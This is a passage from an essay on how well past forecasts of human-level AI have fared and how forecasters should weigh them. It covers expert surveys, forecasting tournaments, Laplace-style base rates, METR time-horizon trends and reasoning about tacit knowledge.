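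The respondents also misjudged what AI could already do. In 2022 they expected a program to beat leading poker players in 2027, but Pluribus had done so in 2019. They made similar mistakes about sorting images and writing simple code. AI research is now so specialised that someone who works on robot arms may not know what language models can do, and people who do not know the current state of the field cannot forecast its next steps well.

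Alexander suspects that people answer partly by choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable, which would mean the 2016 group was accurate partly by luck. If "about six years" is the natural answer for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, people will give it in 2016 and again in 2022. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had kept to the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away.

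### Benchmark contests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so forecasts about it are easy to score. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters from the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any model would reach by June 2022 on two difficult benchmarks. These were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects) and MATH (problems from high-school mathematics competitions).

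The best MMLU score in 2021 was 44 per cent. The forecasters expected it to rise to 57, but it reached 68. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7 per cent to 13 and thought a score above 20 extremely unlikely, but it reached 50. Planned Obsolescence reports that Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower.

His forecasts improved quickly. In mid-2022 he gave a probability distribution for each benchmark's score in July 2023. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and a forecaster can't do much better than that. But he had just seen how fast scores were rising, and he was forecasting only a year ahead.

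The Forecasting Research Institute ran a bigger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then tried to persuade one another in teams. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose outcomes were known. Four concerned AI performance: the scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the gold medal, which AI systems won in July 2025, the probabilities were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

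The participants also greatly underestimated spending. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. One reader of the tournament's report noticed that the experts had lowered their much higher initial estimates after talking to the superforecasters. So the discussion moved the experts away from the right answer, perhaps because they deferred to people with better general forecasting records.

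### Where forecasters expected too much

The results are different for AI questions that aren't about benchmark scores. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to those with good records. The tournament had 111 questions and offered prizes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions that had a clear outcome by June 2023.

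To test for bias, he looked at where each result fell within the probability distribution that Metaculus had given. If the forecasts were unbiased, half the results should fall above the median, a tenth should fall below the tenth percentile, and so on. Across all the questions, this was roughly true. But benchmark scores tended to be higher than predicted, while the number of research papers and the power of the largest supercomputers tended to be lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than predicted, but this could have been chance.

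One interpretation is that AI improves on tests faster than it affects the rest of the world. Prieto has doubts about this, because the supercomputers in question mostly ran scientific simulations and the number of papers over a few months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT had much effect on the economy.

The tournament's forecasts were inaccurate despite the prizes. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which gives 0 to a forecaster who treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and three in ten scored below 0. Predictions for about two years ahead were no worse than those for less than one year ahead. An earlier, smaller series of AI questions, answered by top forecasters and AI safety specialists, averaged 1.77 and showed no detectable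 bias.

Metaculus's forecasts of when general AI will arrive have changed a great deal. Alexander describes two questions. The easier one requires a single system to pass a university entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The harder one requires it to answer expert-level questions in any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test. The date for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google described its new language model, PaLM, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it.

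Some of Metaculus's forecast dates moved later again between 2025 and 2026, even though AI systems improved rapidly on benchmarks. Forecasters may have decided that the remaining abilities are harder than they had thought. Or, for questions with several conditions, they may have been predicting when somebody would arrange all the tests, which has little to do with what the systems can do.

The most detailed evidence of slower progress comes from forecasters who had expected rapid progress. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and greatly surpasses human ability by the end of that year. Early in 2026 they compared its claims about 2025 with what had happened, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule but that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as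 fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the scenario would take 49 months from publication instead of 32, and would end in about May 2029. This calculation is rough because it assumes a constant rate, while the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

The grading is evidence against the scenario's dates but not for a forecast of 2050, and it covers less than a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that the length of programming task a model can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

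### The forecasts of 2026

The table gives the latest forecasts with the definition that each one uses.

| Source | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, easier question | One system that passes several tests, including a Turing test | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, harder question | The same, with harder tests and a Lego set to assemble | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
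| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |

The institute's dates come from the standing panel described in *Introducing LEAP* and are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. A 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 on that condition is therefore about a 40 per cent chance overall (0.8 × 0.5). The panel's date for an overall chance of 50 per cent would be some years later.

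Individual forecasts add to the spread. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 66 per cent of the researchers said that artificial general intelligence already existed or was at most five years away. Playtech reports that 52 per cent of them also thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 per cent must have given both answers, so they either expect a breakthrough within five years or think that one has already happened. As Armstrong and Sotala argued, forecasters are worst at predicting when such insights will come.

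Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since the panel's experts disagree even when they answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a question about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or lower.

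Another source of disagreement is whether AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that the progress made between 2018 and 2024 would soon be repeated in two years. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent when they were asked to assume that AI already did better than human researchers on month-long projects. Forecasters who think such a speed-up is likely will expect human-level AI much sooner than those who extend the present trend, even if they agree about past progress.

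### Do benchmark forecasts carry over?

Forecasters have clearly underestimated benchmark scores. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent results suggested the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress. How far one would move their dates for human-level AI to correct for this depends on the benchmark. In Steinhardt's first contest, MMLU scores rose about 1.8 times as fast as the forecasters expected, and MATH scores rose about seven times as fast. The first ratio would shorten the 18 years between the latest AI Impacts survey and its HLMI date to ten years, and the second would shorten it to two and a half. Driverless cars have taken longer than forecast, so a correction based on them would lengthen the 18 years.

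Benchmarks are also an unusual sample of intellectual work. They contain only problems whose answers somebody can check, and developers can then train their systems on similar problems. The version of the argument from tacit knowledge that machine learning has not refuted concerns tasks for which nobody can supply examples or feedback, which benchmarks leave out. A forecaster who had predicted every MMLU score correctly would still have to guess how much human work resembles MMLU.

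Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used tasks closer to ordinary jobs. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output from people experienced in the work. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad and gradual. If it continues, models will have success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most of these text-based tasks by 2030.

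This is better evidence about jobs than a test of school mathematics, and it suggests that progress on benchmarks reflects something useful. However, the study counted work that was just good enough as a success, and it left out tasks that models cannot do through text. A high success rate on separate tasks also does not mean that a model can do a whole job. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row, with nobody to correct mistakes, and failures are independent, it succeeds between 28 and 74 per cent of the time (0.88¹⁰ to 0.97¹⁰). A system that notices its own errors would do better.

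Long-run forecasts would be easier to judge if the most accurate short-range forecasters agreed about them. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions that had already been resolved and their estimates of long-run risk from AI. Only a few of those questions were about AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship.

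Forecasts about the use of AI at work may eventually provide a better check. Portfolio reports that the institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10 per cent. The outcome will be known in a few years, and it is more closely related to ordinary jobs than the result of a mathematics contest. But the share of hours depends on adoption as well as ability, so a low figure could mean that employers were slow to use systems that were already good enough.

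## What the cases share, and how much they should move a forecaster

People draw two opposite lessons from the history of AI forecasting. Some argue that researchers have promised human-level AI for seventy years and been wrong every time, so today's predictions that it will arrive soon must be wrong too. Others argue that sceptics keep naming things machines will never do, and machines keep doing them, so the remaining doubts will prove wrong too. The table compares the eight cases. "Too optimistic" means the forecaster expected machines to do something sooner than they did, and "too pessimistic" means the reverse.

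| Case | Claim | Grounds | Outcome by late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders, 1950–1970 | Human-level machines within about 10 to 30 years | Early programs that proved theorems and played games | Not met; a chess champion came 30 years late | Too optimistic |
| ALPAC and Lighthill, 1966–1973 | No useful machine translation soon; no general-purpose AI before 2000 | Tests and costs of translation; the combinatorial explosion | Both correct; Lighthill wrong about handwriting and speech | Small; too pessimistic about some tasks |
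| Dreyfus, 1965–1992 | Digital computers will not handle everyday language | People use skills that no rules capture | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about trained networks | Too pessimistic |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Common sense in 250,000 rules; computers that converse by about 1992 | Success of programs with a few hundred rules | Both missed by a wide margin | Too optimistic |
| Computing power, from 1974 | Brain-sized computers, then machines that equal people | Falling price of computing; estimates of the brain | Hardware roughly on time; main dates for intelligence still open | Small for hardware; early dates for intelligence too optimistic |
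| Cars, radiology and hands | Driverless cars by about 2020; sceptics said never in traffic | Prototypes; the tacit skill of drivers | Driverless taxis in some cities since 2020 | Optimists and sceptics both wrong |
| Collins, 1990–2018 | No fluent language without a life in society | Studies of how scientists learn | Fluent by about 2023; severe Turing test still open | Too pessimistic about fluency |
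| Surveys and tournaments, 1972–2026 | Median of 2022 in the first poll; later, modest benchmark scores | The judgment of many researchers | 2022 passed; scores beat most forecasts | Too optimistic in 1972, too pessimistic about recent benchmarks |

Neither lesson holds for every case in the table. A forecaster who had added ten years to every date would have come closer than Simon but done even worse than the experts who gave AI a 9 per cent chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025.

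The forecasters did best when they predicted the same thing they had measured. ALPAC's members had tested machine translations and predicted that good ones were not close. Moravec had decades of data on the price of computing, and his forecasts of that price held up. The big mistakes came when forecasters generalized from what they had measured to something broader. Simon generalized from proofs in logic to the judgment of executives, and Dreyfus from the failure of hand-written rules to the failure of digital computers. Both judged all later methods by the methods of their day, although they reached opposite conclusions.

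The table also contains fewer than eight independent tests. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy knew one another and had seen the same few programs, so their forecasts are closer to one mistake than to four. Dreyfus, Collins and the 2022 survey respondents all failed to anticipate what large language models would be able to do.

### What an unreliable forecast is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. She then hears an expert say that it will. How much this should move her depends on how often experts would say so if it were true and if it were false. If they say "within twenty years" 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false, Bayes' rule gives

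(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22 per cent.

The expert's opinion is nearly worthless, but it still raises her probability slightly. If experts said "within twenty years" equally often whether or not it was true, she would stay at 20 per cent. Her probability would fall below 20 per cent only if they said it more often when it was false than when it was true, and nothing in the eight cases suggests that they do.

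A record of failure therefore does not by itself support a later date, but it does matter to somebody who got an early date by trusting experts. If the same forecaster had believed that experts say "within twenty years" only 30 per cent of the time when that is false, hearing an expert say it would have moved her from 20 per cent to 43. After learning about the record, she should go back to 22 per cent, which is about where she was before the expert spoke. The original 20 per cent needs its own justification.

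### A base rate from seventy years without success

A forecaster can get a starting probability by counting the years in which people tried to build human-level AI and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. He asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. If she starts by treating every possible daily chance of a sunrise as equally likely, then after *N* sunrises in a row the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

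For AI, each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 is a trial, and 70 trials have failed. The probability that the next one fails too is 71/72. If it does, the probability for the year after is 72/73, and so on. Over ten years, nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12 per cent. By the same rule, the chance reaches 50 per cent after another 71 years, in 2097.

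In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson points out an obvious flaw in the rule. Anyone who had applied it at Dartmouth would have given human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson also shows that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Those figures use one-year trials. With two-year trials, the chance for the first decade falls to 83 per cent, and with one-month trials it rises to 99 per cent.

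Davidson keeps the rule's structure but replaces the first-year chance of 50 per cent with a lower one, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*k*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(*k* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case where *k* = 2. (A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson found that it makes little difference within the range he thinks reasonable.)

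He picks the first-trial probability by looking at other things people have tried to achieve:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. He derives a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- Technologies that could transform society and that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He counts about ten and expects fewer than one to succeed in a decade, which suggests a figure below 1/100.
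- Past inventions that transformed work and society. There have been perhaps two, which suggests less than 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve an open one with a chance of about 1/170 a year.

Davidson calls all of these arguments weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

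The table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026, using three possible start dates for serious attempts. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then. The year 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, is an extra example for people who think only deep learning counts.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
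|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule, the choice of start date changes the answer by more than a factor of three, because each failure counts heavily against somebody who expected early success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the start date hardly matters. Somebody who always thought the job would take centuries learns little from seventy years of failure, which lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. This is Davidson's most useful result for judging the track record, because it implies that a very low forecast for the next decade has to come mainly from a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with, rather than from the failures so far.

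The choice of what counts as a trial makes a bigger difference. Davidson also considers counting a trial for each 1 per cent increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or for each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. If that computing power grows fourfold in a year, the year contains about 139 trials. When he wrote, his central estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 were 4 per cent counting calendar years, 8 per cent counting research work and 15 per cent counting computing power. He combined them, with a 10 per cent initial weight on human-level AI being impossible, and got 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

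Davidson's simple model treats each year as a draw that could produce human-level AI. One objection is that progress comes in steps, and the last step cannot succeed before the earlier ones. Davidson tried models with several steps and found that they gave much lower chances in the first decades but came within a factor of two of the simple model later on, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected more basically that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for such a project, so giving it a probability is useless. That goes too far, because anyone who rejects Laplace's 50 per cent is already relying on some idea of how often ambitious projects succeed quickly. But the first-trial probability is still a judgment, and it determines most of the answer.

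The method also ignores what AI systems can do. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists this among the method's weaknesses and notes that it made the near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were far from human level. By late 2026 the same omission may make them too low. A forecaster can start with a base rate of this kind, but if she stops there, the only thing she has used about AI since 1956 is that it has not yet reached human level.

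### Why every expired date is a miss

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it that has come due must have been too early, even if the forecasters were excellent. Suppose a hundred people in 1975 gave dates spread evenly from 1980 to 2080, and the true date turns out to be 2030. Their average would be exactly right, yet by 2026, 46 of their forecasts would have come due, and all 46 would have been too early.

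So until human-level AI arrives, "they have been wrong every time" will be true of forecasts whose dates have passed, whether the forecasters were good or bad. The share of *all* forecasts that have expired is more informative. Almost six in ten forecasts in the 1972 poll have expired, which suggests some optimism, but much less than the founders' record does. Forecasts of narrower events that have since happened, such as a computer beating the world chess champion or reaching a given benchmark score, are more informative still, because they can turn out too early or too late.

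Sceptics who say "never" have the opposite advantage, since only a working machine can refute them. When one appears, they can often restate the claim, such as by moving from chess to go, or from ordinary conversation to conversation with an expert judge. Comparing the number of failed dates with the number of "never" claims not yet refuted therefore favours the sceptics, regardless of who understood AI better.

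Selection also skews forecasts early, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guesses that these two effects together shift forecasts earlier by as much as three decades.

These effects call for different corrections. Anyone relying on quotations from famous researchers should expect the predicted dates to be too early. The same correction would be too large for a survey sent to everyone who published at a conference, because the only selection effect left is the optimism of people who chose the field. A forecast derived from data and published with its reasoning needs no correction for selection, since readers can check the reasoning.

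### The dispute over reference classes

People who say that AI forecasts have always failed often call this argument "the outside view". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the phrase for predicting how a project will turn out from the statistics of similar projects, without studying its details. Someone planning a kitchen renovation, for example, should ask how long other people's renovations took before adding up the time for each of her own tasks. The method has a good record where many similar cases exist.

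Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the phrase has come to cover far more than that. He listed other things people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He found Cotra's model of computing power described as both an outside and an inside view. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class, but the rest benefit from that method's good reputation. He proposed that people stop using the phrase and say which method they mean.

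His test exposes a weakness in the argument from past failures. A forecaster who doubles her estimate of the time because "AI forecasts are always too early" is correcting for a bias, and to do that properly she needs to know how large the bias is and whether other biases pull the other way. Kokotajlo complains that people usually choose the size of the correction by intuition. The tournaments since 2021 show the danger, because a correction learned from Simon's forecasts would have made forecasts of benchmark scores worse.

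A critical reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful idea, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another commenter still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the more moderate proposal sensible, though he stood by his own. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and neither critic defends treating one loose comparison as if it were a set of statistics.

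In an interview that Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes, Kahneman advised people who cannot agree on a reference class to choose several and compare them. If they agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think harder. For human-level AI they disagree badly. Past forecasts of it suggest that it will arrive later than predicted, recent forecasts of test scores suggest that it will arrive sooner, and Davidson's four comparisons differ by a factor of six even before he allows for their uncertainty.

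Forecasts of human-level AI may be best compared with long-range technology forecasts in general. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from the ones people had made. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which left it unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and usually nobody had recorded a simple baseline for comparison. The best data came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics. Their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, although by less than Muehlhauser had expected, and Tetlock had not yet reported any results at 25 years.

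*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022) is more encouraging. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. Researchers searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions, nearly all of which looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke's rate was similar, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, helped by safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky argues that people who study AI forecasts carefully should do better than novelists who were guessing, and that even Asimov's record would be good enough to take such forecasts seriously.

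The argument is a reply to people who think long-range prediction is hopeless. It gives little support to any particular date for human-level AI, because forecasters who are right half the time about what will happen could be right much less often about when. A forum post called *Futurism's Track Record* describes this pattern, in which futurists judge well what technology will make possible but expect it too early, while educated opinion in general greatly underestimates it. The post offers this as an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the founders well, since nearly everything Simon predicted for 1967 eventually happened or came close.

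Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, reached a much harsher verdict after scoring people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent of his predictions right, and the highest scorer got 10 per cent. Luu gave Kurzweil 7 per cent for a list of predictions that an admirer had cited as evidence of 86 per cent accuracy. The gap mostly reflects how strictly the judges read the predictions, so a single percentage can settle little. Luu's comparison of methods is more useful. He found that people who applied one big idea to everything did badly, while those who knew a subject in depth and studied their own mistakes did better. But he picked the better forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

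The same problem affects a newer argument, that people should trust the forecasters who were right about AI. The journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015 and now thinks he was badly wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he gives much more weight to the community that took the idea seriously. He cites two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately and mainly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. This is good evidence of their judgment over a year, but weaker evidence about 2040. Matthews also admits that a related group, the futurists known as Extropians, got much else badly wrong, and he works for an organisation that funds people in this community. His conclusion is modest, though. He listens to claims he would once have dismissed, and still doubts many of them.

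### Do measured trends make forecasts different now?

Simon had a handful of programs and no way to measure how fast they were improving. Moravec had a measure, but it was of computers rather than of what they could do. Forecasters now have a measure of ability, and the best-known comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted. For each model it fits a curve of roughly this form:

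*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and β says how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on an earlier set of tasks. A forecaster can use these rates to estimate when the horizon will grow from a working day of 8 hours to a working year of 2,000, a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. That would take 2.9 years at the faster rate, 3.6 at the slower one, and 4.7 if horizons double every seven months, as they did over the longer period from 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same update, extrapolates the recent trend to a median of three years until human-level AI, but predicts that progress will slow once companies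 can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the trend itself could be wrong.

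Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A small improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, requires a much larger one. A trend line that includes horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may exaggerate how fast models were improving in that range, so a forecaster should put more weight on the trend beyond 30 minutes.

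The largest doubt is whether the trend carries over to other kinds of work. METR needs tasks that it can score, and companies can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a METR update, included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

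Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the same gap appears in work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's chart implies. The length of task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart or *AI 2027* would predict. These data are better evidence about real work than any benchmark, but they cover only a few months. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

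Another METR study points the other way. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. If this continues, a forecaster who extends the old trend will underestimate progress. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

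Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes serious limits to the estimate. The index of progress uses tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Employees gave far higher estimates, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

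People who extrapolate trends have predicted both too much change and too little. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was steady or slowing. Shannon warned of the opposite mistake in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight line, although technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they cannot foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

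Forecasts based on time horizons have an important advantage over the founders' forecasts because they can be proved wrong within months, soon enough for a forecaster to change her mind. But nobody has established what horizon would amount to human-level AI, or how well success on scorable tasks predicts success on other tasks. A forecaster who reads a date straight off the chart is making the same kind of leap Simon made, from what was measured to something broader.

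### From an objection to a probability of delay

The argument from tacit knowledge is about this leap, and it can help a forecaster if she applies it to particular tasks. The general claim that machines lack tacit knowledge is too vague to turn into a probability. But the objection still has force where developers lack instructions, examples and feedback, so for a specific task she can estimate the probability that all three will stay scarce until a given year.

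Past objections give a rough idea of how long the delays last. Dreyfus named expert chess and translation in 1965, and machines took 32 years to master chess and almost 60 to master translation. Levy and Murnane named the left turn across traffic in 2004, and machines took about 16 years to master it. The fluent language that Collins discussed in 2018 took about five. The delays have become shorter, probably because developers now collect examples instead of writing rules. But this list contains only tasks that machines have mastered, and including unfinished ones, such as matching the skill of human hands, would make the typical delay longer.

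New results can then change the estimate for a task. Suppose the forecaster gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would still be worse than specialists at designing useful tests of AI in 2040. She thinks METR's finding of no useful designs in 2026 had a 90 per cent chance if AI will still lag in 2040, and a 70 per cent chance if it will have caught up by then. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises from 25 to 30 per cent. The change is small because she considers the 2026 finding likely in both cases.

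The table adds two more tasks. Its percentages are only illustrations, and each is conditional on AI matching people by 2040 at written work that is easy to check.

| Task | What developers lack | Chance that AI still lags in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests of AI that specialists find useful | Quick feedback on whether a design is any good | 30% |
| Deciding which new ideas in a small research field deserve attention | Records of how members discuss ideas they reject | 40% |
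| Washing and dressing a frail person at home | Recordings of touch, and safe ways to practise | 60% |

Suppose she also gives AI a 50 per cent chance of matching people at easily checked written work by 2040, and takes these tasks to represent all the remaining obstacles. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work, must be able to do the first two tasks but not the third. If the obstacles are independent, the probability that AI overcomes both is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and her forecast for 2040 falls from 50 to 21 per cent. If a single advance would remove both, so that the harder task always comes last, the probability is 60 per cent and her forecast is 30 per cent. For machines that can do every task, including physical care, the same two calculations give 8 and 20 per cent.

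The tacit-knowledge objection is now a forecast that new evidence can raise or lower. If specialists began to find many AI-designed tests useful, the forecaster might cut the first figure in the table from 30 to 10 per cent. Her forecast for intellectual work would then rise from 21 to 27 per cent if the obstacles are independent. If one advance would remove both obstacles, her forecast would stay at 30 per cent, because choosing between research ideas would still be the last task AI mastered.
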